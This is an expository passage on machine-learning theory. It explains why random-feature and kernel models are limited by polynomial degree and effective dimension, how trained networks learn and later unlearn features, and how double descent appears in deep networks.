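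They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on how we describe it. For instance, minimum-norm regression trained on one example with features (1, 2) and label 5 predicted 4 for features (2, 1). If we measure the first feature in units a tenth as large, the training features become (10, 2) and the new input becomes (20, 1). The model can still represent the same functions, but the minimum-norm prediction changes to 9.7.

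Belkin, Hsu and colleagues do prove a theorem about individual interpolators. Suppose the labels have no noise, the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and the target h* belongs to the function space of the Gaussian kernel. With high probability, any interpolator h in that space then differs from the target by less than

A exp(−B (n/log n)^(1/d)) × (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

everywhere in the cube, where A and B are positive constants. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest bound. However, the bound is useful only if the target itself has a small norm, so the theorem supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' view that the preference for simplicity is an assumption about the task. It also explains little about MNIST, because with n = 10,000 and d = 784 the quantity (n/log n)^(1/d) is only 1.009.

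Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption, including that the world is simple and that people build data sets with simple patterns in them. The most concrete is to look for suitable structure in individual domains, such as natural images. Random-feature theory fits this approach because its formulas predict low error when the target lies mainly along features with large variance.

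### A disagreement about facts or about names

For random features, the dispute is mostly about which measure to call "complexity". Nobody disputes the test errors, and every proposed measure is computed from the same features and the same fit. The table shows how the measures behave past the threshold, with features scaled by 1/√N.

| Measure | As N grows past n | Same for true and random labels? |
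|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | rises | yes |
| Feature-similarity complexity | rises slightly | yes |
| Coefficients fitted to principal components | stays at n | yes |
| Effective parameters on new inputs | falls | yes |
| Norm of the weights | falls | no |

Zhang and colleagues' argument rules out the first four as explanations of why a model predicts well after fitting true labels and badly after fitting random ones, because only the norm can differ between the two fits.

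The measures suggest different effects of label noise. Suppose we add noise of known variance to the training labels and record how much the test error rises at each width. If a more complex model is one that noise harms more, the number of weights and the feature-similarity measure suggest that this rise should grow with width, while effective parameters suggest that it should shrink. In the random-feature example, the rise at infinite width is only about a quarter of the rise at N = 2n, so effective parameters are the better measure of the kind of complexity that causes overfitting. Allerbo and Schön could reasonably reply that their measure describes a different property, the range of functions a model offers.

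In trained networks the question is partly empirical, because the weights s_i(x) depend on the labels and the link between effective parameters and noise is no longer exact. A fair test would use the same initialisation, step size and stopping rule at every width. If the second descent disappeared, the change of training procedure would explain the original curve. The test could also average the predictions of several networks. Allerbo and Schön prove, under mild conditions, that averaging different models with fixed kernels raises their complexity measure, but in their experiments with forests, averaging lowered the effective number of parameters. If averaging trained networks also raises the first measure and lowers the second, the change in the error caused by noise would show which one tracks overfitting when the features are learned.

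## What a model with fixed features cannot learn

The test error of a random-feature model falls again past the interpolation threshold, but it can level off well above zero even when the labels contain no noise. With a random first layer, the model learns simple functions of the input easily. The number of hidden units and examples it needs to learn more complicated functions grows very quickly with the input dimension d.

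### The degree barrier

We can split a function of d numbers into uncorrelated constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out which of these parts a model with fixed features can learn. They took the inputs to be evenly spread over a sphere of radius √d and the first-layer vectors to be random unit vectors.

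If N is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1) for some whole number k, and training examples are unlimited, the random-feature model learns the target's parts up to degree k almost perfectly and learns almost nothing of the parts above degree k. The lowest test error it can reach is therefore the total variance of those higher-degree parts.

An infinitely wide model also learns only the parts up to degree k when the number of training examples is between d^k and d^(k+1). This limit applies to every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, including the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth.

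At the same width, the neural tangent model can learn polynomials one degree higher than the random-feature model can, because it has d times as many weights. With equal numbers of weights, the two models can learn polynomials up to the same degree.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found in simulations that, for d between 20 and 100, the random-feature model predicted a simple quadratic target no better than a constant would. The tangent model learned the quadratic target but did no better than a constant on a cubic one, a sum of functions of single coordinates. When they pointed each first-layer vector along one coordinate axis and trained only the output weights, the error on the cubic target fell well below that of a constant prediction. A network of this size can therefore represent the target, but the vectors in a randomly drawn first layer point in the wrong directions.

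### Counting polynomials

The barrier comes from the number of independent functions of each degree k, which is about d^k/k! on a sphere in d dimensions when d is large. The table gives the exact numbers for d = 1,000.

| Degree k | Independent functions of degree k | d^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 thousand |
| 2 | 500,499 | 1 million |
| 3 | 167,166,000 | 1 billion |

A random-feature model predicts with a weighted sum of N random functions. Its first-layer weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average these functions approximate all functions of degree k equally well. The N functions span at most N dimensions, so if there are B_k independent functions of degree k, they capture on average at most N/B_k of the variance of any degree-k target. With 1,000 input dimensions and N = 10,000 hidden units, this limit is 2% for a quadratic target and 0.006% for a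 cubic one.

A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of n functions K(x, x_i), one for each training input, so the same argument limits its share to n/B_k. Ghorbani and colleagues use this parallel in their proof, replacing the first-layer vectors with the training inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, learning quadratic structure therefore takes on the order of a million examples, and learning cubic structure takes on the order of a billion.

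When N and n are both finite, both limits apply. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that the smaller of the two determines the degree, and *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) proved a form of this symmetry between N and n.

A model with fixed features needs just as many examples when the target is single-index, meaning that it depends only on the input's projection onto one direction. Montanari and Zhong used such a target in their simulations with d = 20, with 40% of its variance in degree 1, 40% in degree 2 and 20% in degree 4. There are 8,645 independent functions of degree 4 in 20 dimensions, so an infinitely wide tangent model trained on 444 examples can capture on average at most 5% of the degree-4 part. The measured test error stayed well above zero at about this sample size. According to Montanari, networks that learn the direction can bring the error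 on single-index targets close to zero.

### A floor that width does not remove

In the proportional regime, N and n are fixed multiples of d, and the model can learn only the linear part of the target. The error in Mei and Montanari's exact formula therefore cannot fall below F*², the variance of the target's nonlinear part. Making the network infinitely wide does not remove this limit. The infinite-width kernel can represent nonlinear functions, but n is still only a multiple of d, which is too few samples to learn them.

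The counting argument also explains why Mei and Montanari found nearly the same test errors for three targets, one with label noise of variance 0.5 and two with different quadratic terms of the same variance. They used n = 300 examples in d = 100 dimensions. There are 5,049 independent quadratic functions in 100 dimensions, so a model trained on 300 examples can capture on average at most 6% of a quadratic term, however wide the model is.

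The table gives the predicted test error for all three targets as λ approaches zero, including any noise in the test labels.

| Hidden units per example, N/n | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| Infinite | 0.69 |

No predictor can have an error below 0.5 on the noisy target, so the widest model's error of 0.69 is only 0.19 above the minimum. A perfect predictor would have zero error on either quadratic target, and most of the model's 0.69 error there comes from structure it did not learn.

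Explaining the shape of a test-error curve is therefore a different task from explaining how low it goes. The random-feature formulas correctly predict the peak and the second fall for all three targets, but we cannot tell from the curve alone whether the remaining error is noise or a pattern that a better method would learn. A trained network could have a peak in the same place, for the same reason, and still reach a much lower error.

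### A single hidden unit as the target

A network with one hidden unit can represent the target max(0, w·x) exactly, and gradient descent on that unit can learn such targets from about d log d examples under some technical conditions. When w has length 1, about 73% of the target's variance is linear, 23% is quadratic, none is cubic and 3% is of higher degree. A kernel machine with between d and d² examples therefore misses 27% of the variance. With more than d² examples it misses 3%, and it cannot improve on this until the number of examples approaches d⁴.

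Any fixed accuracy thus costs some fixed power of d, and the power rises as the required accuracy increases. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that for extremely high accuracy the cost becomes exponential. Their main theorem has these conditions:

- The inputs are standard normal vectors in d dimensions, and d is larger than some constant.
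- The target is max(0, w*·x + b*), where w* is any vector of length d³ and b* is a suitable number between −6d⁴ − 1 and 6d⁴ + 1.
- Each feature is a function of Wx, where the rows of the matrix W are random unit vectors. The typical size of a feature may grow exponentially with d, but only up to a certain rate.
- The squared error is at most 1/50.

With high probability, the number of features multiplied by the largest output weight must then be at least exp(cd)/(200d⁴), where c is a positive constant. A model this accurate therefore needs exponentially many features, exponentially large weights, or both. The theorem covers ordinary random features and random networks with many layers. A companion theorem applies to almost any kind of feature, including kernels, but guarantees only that some w* is hard to fit, not that every w* is.

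The proof uses a function that oscillates many times along one direction, like a sine wave. If that direction is random, the average squared correlation between the wave and any fixed feature shrinks exponentially with d, so a sum of features with moderate weights cannot reproduce the wave. But about 6d² hidden units of the form max(0, w·x + b) can add up to the wave exactly, so random features must fail to approximate at least one of those units. Since the inputs and the rows of W are distributed symmetrically in all directions, the failure does not depend on the direction of w*.

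The required accuracy is much stricter than 1/50 suggests. If we divide the target by d³, its weight vector has length 1 and the permitted squared error becomes 1/(50d⁶). For d = 1,000, that is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Yehudai and Shamir note this trade-off between the length of w* and the permitted error. Their theorem shows that random features cannot explain how gradient descent could learn an ordinary hidden unit almost exactly with a network of reasonable size, but it does not show that random features approximate such a unit badly.

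Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) confirmed this by proving that the number of random features must grow exponentially with d, whatever the output weights. The proof had to rule out approximations with fewer features as well as exact representations. According to *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025), the 2020 paper also found a case in which approximation needs exponentially fewer features than exact representation.

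### When the inputs favour the right directions

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, found that kernel machines were clearly more accurate than a linear model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of photographs of clothing, and about as accurate as a trained two-layer network. This is surprising because the degree barrier seems to imply that a kernel machine should do no better than a linear model on this dataset. Its images have 784 pixels each, and the 60,000 training images are well below 784², or about 615,000.

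Their explanation is that images are not evenly spread over a sphere. Most of the variation between images is in their low spatial frequencies, the broad areas of light and dark, and the label depends mainly on these too. To study this, they let the target depend on only d₀ of the d input directions and gave those directions R times the variance of the others. The degree barrier still holds, but with d replaced by an effective dimension:

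d_eff = max(d₀, d/R)

The table shows the effect for d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10. The last two columns are orders of magnitude.

| Variance ratio R | Effective dimension | Examples for quadratic structure | Examples for cubic structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Roughly, a model with the infinite-width kernel learns a feature well if the feature's variance exceeds the kernel's hidden penalty per training example, which is of order 1/n. For a degree-k function of the relevant directions, the variance is of order (R/d)^k, so n must exceed (d/R)^k. Once the relevant directions account for most of the total variance, increasing R further only rescales the inputs, and the effective dimension stays at d₀.

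Ghorbani and colleagues tested the formula with d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and a target of degree 4. The kernel's error curves for different values of R nearly coincided when plotted against log n / log d_eff. A trained network had a much lower error. Its error also rose as R fell, though less quickly, and the theory does not explain this rise.

Two further experiments used altered versions of real images. The first added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images in Fashion-MNIST, which spread the inputs more evenly. The random-feature, tangent and kernel models quickly lost accuracy, while the trained two-layer network lost much less. The second replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The images still varied most in their low frequencies, but these now carried no information about the label. Again the tangent kernel lost accuracy much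 faster than the trained network. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and its tangent kernel.

Together, the tests suggest that a kernel needs both inputs that vary mainly in a few directions and a target that depends on those directions. Unlike a network that trains its first layer, a kernel cannot increase the weight it gives to the other directions.

### Where images and text depart from the theory

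The effective dimension is only a rough guide for real images, because in the model the relevant directions form a flat subspace that is the same for every input. But when an object moves across a photograph, the pixel values follow a curved path. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that real images are better described by nonlinear structure, such as having few large coefficients in a wavelet basis (a set of small localised patterns).

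The theorems also require a kernel that treats all directions in the input space alike. The kernels of fully connected networks meet this condition, but those of convolutional networks compare small patches of neighbouring pixels. The polynomial count therefore does not apply directly to convolutional kernels, which may learn some high-degree functions from far fewer examples.

Text is even further from these assumptions. Words are discrete symbols, so we have to choose a numerical encoding before the inputs have a variance or an effective dimension. Language models usually learn this encoding during training. A kernel applied to a learned encoding may do well, but part of its performance then comes from features learned during that training.

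## What changes when the first layer is trained

When training changes the first layer, the features depend on the labels, so a network can concentrate them on the directions that matter for the task. A single gradient step can be enough. But if training continues until the network fits noisy labels exactly, it may lose those directions.

### One large step on the first layer

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, took one gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network and then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples. They used the mean-field scaling, standard normal inputs and vectors w_j of length about 1. The network's output is close to zero at the start, so the step moves w_j by an amount proportional to

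a_j × (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(w_j·xᵢ) xᵢ

Ba and colleagues prove that replacing σ′ with its average value hardly changes this step. Every w_j then moves along the same vector, β̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is an estimate of the coefficients β of the target's linear part. The cosine of the angle between β̂ and β is about

F₁ / √(F₁² + V d/n)

where F₁ is the length of β and V is the mean squared label. For the noiseless target tanh(u·x), where u is a vector of length 1, F₁ is 0.61 and V is 0.39. The cosine is then 0.56 with n = d/2, 0.84 with n = 2.5d and 0.95 with n = 10d. A few examples per dimension are therefore enough to find the direction approximately.

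The size of the step determines whether the network benefits from learning the direction. A small step moves each w_j a distance of order 1/√N. Ba and colleagues prove that, for odd activation functions, the features still behave like linear functions of the input plus noise. The step lowers the test error, but not below the variance of the target's nonlinear part, and the gain disappears when N is much larger than d.

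A large step moves each w_j a distance comparable to its own length. The input to a hidden unit then becomes G + κs, where G is the random part from the starting weights, s is the projection of x on the learned direction, and κ depends on the unit. Averaging σ(G + κs) over many units cancels the random part and leaves a nonlinear function of s.

For example, suppose the activation function and the target are both the error function erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. If κ = √3, the average of erf(G + κs) over G is exactly erf(s). About 9% of this target's variance is nonlinear. A kernel machine cannot learn that part while n is proportional to d, but the test error after one large step is at most a constant times d/n if n/d is large enough. If both functions are tanh, the network also does better than any such kernel machine. For other combinations, one step may not be enough.

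*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) calculates the test error after such a step by treating the network as a random-feature model whose first-layer vectors share an extra component. This model can learn nonlinear functions of the projection s but only linear functions of the rest of the input. The derivation uses the replica method, which is not rigorous, but its predictions closely match simulations. In one simulation with the target tanh(u·x) and d = N = 2,000, the network's output was nearly linear in u·x without the first-layer step. After a step computed from 2.5d examples, it followed the tanh curve accurately.

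### Finding several directions

A step along β̂ recovers only one direction. The method of Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, recovers several by first subtracting the best linear fit from the labels. The leading part of the gradient for w_j is then proportional to Mw_j, where M is the average Hessian of the target. If the target depends on only r directions, Mw_j lies in their span. A penalty in the same step cancels the starting weights, leaving only the gradient term in the new w_j. Because the starting w_j differ, the new ones can span all r directions.

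For a polynomial target of degree p, this procedure needs about d²r + dr^p examples, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on M, while a kernel machine needs about d^p. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, that is about 2 million examples for the procedure and a trillion for the kernel machine. The network can also reuse its features to learn another polynomial of the same degree in the same directions. This only requires retraining the output weights, which takes about r^p examples, regardless of d.

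The theorem requires M to have rank r. The single-index target (u·x)³ − 3(u·x) fails this condition because its second derivative averages to zero, so the gradient step gives no information about u. Damian and colleagues argue that any gradient-based method probably needs about d^(p/2) examples to learn some degree-p targets of this kind, but their argument is partly heuristic because it treats sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

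### Training both layers until the labels fit

These results fit the output weights only after the first layer has stopped moving, and they do not follow training to an exact fit of noisy labels. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, train both layers together by gradient flow, without a penalty. Their network is

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

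The w_j start in random directions and keep length 1, and all the output weights start at the same value a₀. The inputs are standard normal, and the labels are y = g(u·x) plus noise of variance τ². Montanari and Urbani let n and d grow together and then let N grow with n/(Nd) fixed, so a wider network is also trained on more examples per dimension. They put a factor of ½ in both errors, which makes τ²/2 the lowest possible test error.

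For each training example, the residual yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is a random function of the weights, because the input and the noise are random. To make the problem tractable, they approximate these n functions by independent Gaussian random functions with the same means and covariances. Dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics, then gives equations for a few quantities that describe the whole network. The most important are the common output weight a(t) and the projection v(t) of each w_j on the target direction u.

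### Fitting pure noise requires large output weights

Suppose first that the labels are pure noise. If the network fits them all, (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ) is about τ². But even the best-placed hidden unit correlates only weakly with the noise: (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢσ(w·xᵢ) is at most of order τ√(d/n) for every direction w. Since f averages the terms a_jσ(w_j·x), the typical size of the output weights must be at least of order

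τ√(n/d)

which grows like √N when n/(Nd) is fixed. With n/(Nd) = 0.3 and N = 10,000, it is 55τ, up to a constant.

When the output weights start at this order, a₀ = γ₀√N, and γ₀ is above a threshold, the network fits the noise in a time of order 1. Its output weights hardly change, although the first-layer weights w_j may change direction substantially. If γ₀ is below the threshold, the training error first levels off at a positive value. The output weights then grow slowly until, at times of order N, they reach the threshold and the network fits the noise.

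If a₀ does not grow with N, the training error stays near τ²/2, the error of always predicting zero, until times of order N. The w_j already change direction substantially at times of order √N, but the output weights are still too small for this to affect the error much.

While the output weights grow, everything else adjusts quickly to their current size. At any moment, the training error is close to the value it would eventually reach if we froze the output weights at that size. Montanari and Urbani do not know whether the two errors match exactly in the limit of very wide networks. Their equations agreed well with simulations of networks, even though the simulations used stochastic gradient descent instead of gradient flow.

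### Learning a direction and then losing it

With a real pattern in the labels and a small a₀, training starts very differently. In a wide network, the quantities a and v at first follow two ordinary differential equations:

dv/dt = a (1 − v²) [ c′(v) − a v h′(v²) ]

da/dt = c(v) − a h(v²)

(A suitable unit of time removes a constant factor.) Here h(q) is the average of σ(G₁)σ(G₂) and c(q) that of σ(G₁)g(G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are standard normal variables with correlation q. The training and test errors are both close to

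½ [ τ² + E g(G)² − 2a c(v) + a² h(v²) ]

The c term measures how well the network matches the target, and the h term is the size of the network's output.

If the target function g equals the activation function σ and has a linear part, then c and h are the same function, and a and v both approach 1. Every hidden unit points along u, and the test error approaches τ²/2. The linear part makes v start growing immediately, for the same reason that the first gradient step found the direction in Ba and colleagues' work.

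Much later, the network begins to fit the noise. The output weights grow to order √N and the projection v shrinks to order 1/√N. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". The table shows the stages for h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6 and τ = 0.3, in the limit of large width.

| Stage | Output weight a | Projection v | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | order 1 | 0 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
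| Direction learned | 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Noise fitted | order √N | order 1/√N | 0 | about 0.13–0.15 |

The range in the last row comes from a formula that Montanari and Urbani derive for networks with large starting weights. Networks with small starting weights appear to end in nearly the same state.

The sizes of a and v explain why the final test error is close to that of a fixed kernel. The network's component of degree k along u is proportional to av^k. If a is of order √N and v of order 1/√N, the linear component av keeps a constant size, but the cubic component av³ shrinks like 1/N. The network therefore predicts the linear part of the target but not the nonlinear part, as a kernel machine would with this amount of data.

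With a₀ of order √N, the network largely skips the feature-learning stage. It learns the best linear approximation within a time of order 1/N. The w_j then turn a long way, but at right angles to u. The training error falls because the network is fitting noise, and the test error does not improve. In the example, the test error never falls below 0.128, nearly three times the lowest possible value.

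Montanari and Urbani ran stochastic gradient descent on actual networks for the same example, with d = 200 and n/(Nd) = 0.3. At that ratio, a network with 100 hidden units has 20,000 first-layer weights and is trained on 6,000 examples. The networks learned first and overfitted later, much as the equations predicted.

The best time to stop training is therefore soon after the network has learned the direction. In a wide random-feature model with a strong enough signal, fitting the labels exactly gave the lowest test error, but here it roughly triples the error, mostly because the network loses a pattern it had already learned.

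### Why wider networks overfit later

Gradient flow changes each output weight at a rate proportional to the correlation between that unit's output and the residuals. For a real pattern, this correlation does not depend on the width. Montanari and Urbani measure time so that learning the pattern takes time of order 1. For noise, the correlation is at most of order √(d/n), which shrinks like 1/√N. On pure noise, the output weights therefore grow like t/√N and reach the size √N needed to fit the noise only at times of order N.

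Single-index data lead to a similar delay in overfitting. Once the units point along u, the pattern in the labels keeps them there, and the output weights at first drift by an amount proportional to t/N. This drift also becomes important at times of order N, but the numerical solutions do not show exactly how quickly overfitting then proceeds.

The result depends on keeping n/(Nd) fixed. If we repeat the estimate in terms of n/d, overfitting starts at a time of order n/d, in units of the time needed to learn the direction, regardless of the width. On this estimate, wider networks overfit later because they are given more data, and widening a network without adding data might not delay overfitting at all.

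### Which parts have a proof

Montanari and Urbani prove two results about the original network, without the Gaussian approximation. First, no output weight can grow faster than linearly in time. If the activation function is bounded and does not change too steeply, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

constant × (a₀ + a₁t)² / √N

where a₁ does not depend on N. A network with small starting weights therefore cannot overfit much before a time of order N^(1/4). For N = 10,000 this is 10, up to constants, far earlier than the predicted time of order 10,000.

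The second result shows that, under slightly stronger conditions, the network stays close to the solution of the two differential equations up to a time of order (log N)^(1/3). This supports the account of how the network starts to learn the direction.

The account of the later stages relies on the Gaussian approximation, numerical solutions and non-rigorous calculations for large N. That account includes the growth of the output weights to order √N, the loss of the direction and the final test error. The simulations support it, but only for particular activation functions and moderate sizes.

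### Unlearning without overfitting

A network can also lose a direction without memorising anything. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) study networks that receive new examples at every step and so cannot overfit old ones. For wide networks, they obtain the same two equations for a and v, apart from the unit of time. Montanari and Urbani assumed that the target and activation functions were the same when they guaranteed a test error near τ²/2. Imai and colleagues show what can happen when the two functions differ.

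Suppose the linear parts of the two functions have the same sign but the quadratic parts have opposite signs. Units that point along u then reproduce the linear part of the target but give the quadratic part the wrong sign. The network can reduce this error by increasing a and decreasing v while keeping av constant. This preserves the linear part of its output and shrinks the quadratic part, which is proportional to av². If a₀ is large enough, v rises, then falls towards zero like t^(−1/3). With a smaller a₀, the units may stay aligned with u.

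In this version of unlearning, the test error keeps falling as the direction disappears, but it levels off at about the error of a linear fit. A large a₀ is therefore harmful here too, even without repeated data. The conditions and rates assume that v adjusts much faster than a, which happens in numerical solutions but has been proved only for small v. In simulations with 500 and 1,000 hidden units, the alignment also declined gradually while the output weights grew.

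Some networks go through the stages in the opposite order, fitting their training data early and beginning to predict well only much later. This is called grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) analyses grokking in two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime, where the useful features develop after memorisation. This analysis includes a penalty on the weights and Montanari and Urbani's does not, so the two results do not contradict each other.

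### What random labels leave in the first layer

Random labels contain no direction to learn, but the inputs may have structure. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels can transfer this structure to the first layer. If the inputs are Gaussian and centred at zero, and the starting weights have no preferred direction, the principal components of the trained first-layer weights match those of the inputs on average.

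The proof uses symmetry. If the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along every other axis, any rotation that leaves the first axis in place also leaves their distribution unchanged. The random labels and starting weights have no preferred direction, so the trained weights must have the same symmetry. Their variance can differ along the first axis, but it must be equal along all the others. In Montanari and Urbani's pure-noise problem, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so this difference in variance cannot occur.

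The proposition does not determine how much the weights vary along each component. In experiments, the weights' variance along a component typically rose with the inputs' variance along it, then fell for the components with the largest input variance. Maennel and colleagues also observed approximate alignment in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels.

The alignment can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Because larger weights can also speed up training, they then scaled the weights back to their original overall size before training the network on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images. It fitted the new images faster than a network with fresh random weights, whether the new labels were true or random. With true labels, however, the final test accuracy was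 lower than without the first round of training.

In a small network with one convolutional layer, new random filters with the same covariance as the trained ones reproduced almost the whole gain in training speed. In a network with three convolutional layers, starting filters calculated for every layer from the images alone, without any training on random labels, raised training accuracy after 100 steps from 31% to 41% and test accuracy from 31% to 40%. After 1,000 steps, the gain in test accuracy was only 3 percentage points.

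The first round of training slowed the second when the starting weights had a different scale and the number of random classes was different. Soon after the switch to new labels, many units in the later layers stopped responding to most images, which reduced the network's usable capacity. Widening smaller convolutional networks lessened the problem.

A model with frozen features cannot show either effect, because training on random labels changes its output weights but not its kernel, which determines how fast it learns.

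## How far the account carries over to trained deep networks

Random-feature and tangent models predict the shape of the test-error curve well for deep networks with every layer trained. Like the models, these networks have a peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, and noise, extra data and averaging affect it much as the theory predicts. The models are much less successful at predicting how accurate a trained network becomes, because the network's features keep improving as it sees more data.

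### The peak in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for double descent in networks that were standard at the time. They trained five-layer convolutional networks and ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They also trained transformers, the architecture used in today's language models, to translate German into English and English into French. They varied the width of each network and trained it for a long time, up to 4,000 epochs for the ResNets.

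With 5% to 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the networks widened. Without added noise, it only levelled off near the threshold. On CIFAR-100 and the translation tasks, test error peaked even without added noise. In random-feature theory, any part of the target that a model cannot represent acts like label noise, so test error can peak even when the labels are clean. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation.

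To predict where test error peaks, "Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. For a random-feature model, this is the number of features, N. In the paper's test with random Fourier features on Fashion-MNIST, the peak followed the line N = n, where n is the number of training examples. For deep networks, effective model complexity also depends on how the network is trained. Data augmentation, label noise and extra training examples all moved the peak towards wider networks.

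Label noise shifts the peak, which is harder to explain with fixed features. A linearised network needs the same width to fit any list of labels exactly, so noise should not move the threshold. But noisy labels take longer to fit, and these networks were trained for a limited time. They were also classifiers, which need less capacity when the labels follow a pattern. A fixed kernel with the same time limit and definition of a fit could therefore show a similar shift.

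### Peaks in training time and in the amount of data

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they held the width fixed and trained for longer. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, test error fell and then rose, and in small ones it only fell. The second fall over time appeared only when the labels contained noise.

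A model with fixed features can also do this if it learns some features much faster than others. Recall that by time t, gradient flow has fitted a share 1 − exp(−κt) of whatever lies along a feature with eigenvalue κ. If that feature carries a part of the target with squared size 1, and completely fitting the noise along it adds an error v, its contribution to the excess test error is

exp(−2κt) + v (1 − exp(−κt))²

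In one example, a fast feature has κ = 1 and v = 0.8, and a slow one has κ = 0.01 and v = 0.05. The total error starts at 2.0, falls to 1.43 at t = 0.8, and rises to 1.70 at t = 4.5 as the model fits the noise along the fast feature. It then falls to about 0.85 as the model learns the slow feature. Without noise, the error in this example falls throughout.

More data can also raise the error. Transformers of some sizes translated worse when trained on 18,000 sentences instead of 4,000. Some of the convolutional networks did no better with four times as many images. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in linear regression.

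The strongest evidence that deep networks and random-feature models share a mechanism comes from averaging. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near the peak in test error, as it does for random features. Test error rises and falls in many different models, but this result suggests that the peak has a similar cause in both cases, an unstable fit that varies with the starting weights.

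Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, although it remained for ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this is one reason studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not find double descent. The peak therefore rarely affects how people choose a model's size, though it is useful for testing theories.

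### Random and trained layers in deep linear networks

Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, compare training only the last layer of a deep network with training all its layers. To make the problem solvable, they leave out the activation function, so every network computes a linear function of its input. They also replace gradient descent with a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data. Their formulas come from the non-rigorous replica method but agree with numerical checks.

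With frozen random layers, test error becomes infinite, even without label noise, when the narrowest layer has as many units as there are examples and is narrower than the input. The table gives the error of the minimum-norm interpolator for one hidden layer, n = d/4 and noiseless labels. We obtain these values from their formula by setting the random spread of the weights to zero. For comparison, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

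| Hidden units per input dimension, N/d | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| Infinite | 0.75 |

A narrow random layer causes this peak by discarding part of the input. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find no peak at any width when all the layers are trained, because widening a fully trained linear network does not let it fit more examples. It can represent every linear function even with one hidden unit per layer. With noisy labels, both kinds of network still have a peak as n grows.

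Extra units do add new functions in a nonlinear network, so we should not expect the peak in test error to disappear as width grows. Nakkiran et al. and Belkin, Hsu et al. both found such a peak when they trained all layers. The linear result shows only that training removes one cause of the peak, a fixed layer that discards useful information.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also find that, near the infinite-width limit, the largest correction to the test error is the same for random and trained layers. The two errors differ by a term of order (n/N)², or about 1% when N = 10n. A small departure from the infinite-width prediction is therefore not evidence that a network has learned features.

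### How fast the error falls with more data

A kernel could match the shape of a network's test-error curve and still need far more data to reach the same error. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested this in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* by fitting the error to a power law, error ∝ n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. They compared a convolutional network with its tangent kernel at the start of training and with the infinite-width version of that kernel. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in a large set of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10.

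| Model | Exponent β | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 |
| Tangent kernel of the untrained network | 0.185 | 42 |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the amount of data, and it does not come from a particular training setting. The network's exponent was between 0.26 and 0.34 with different widths, a learning rate ten times lower or three times higher, steps computed from all the data, or no early stopping.

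Vyas and colleagues then took the tangent kernel of the trained network and fitted it to the same examples, which gave nearly the same test error as the network. The network's predictions are thus close to those of a kernel machine, but the kernel depends on the labels, so calculating it requires training the network first.

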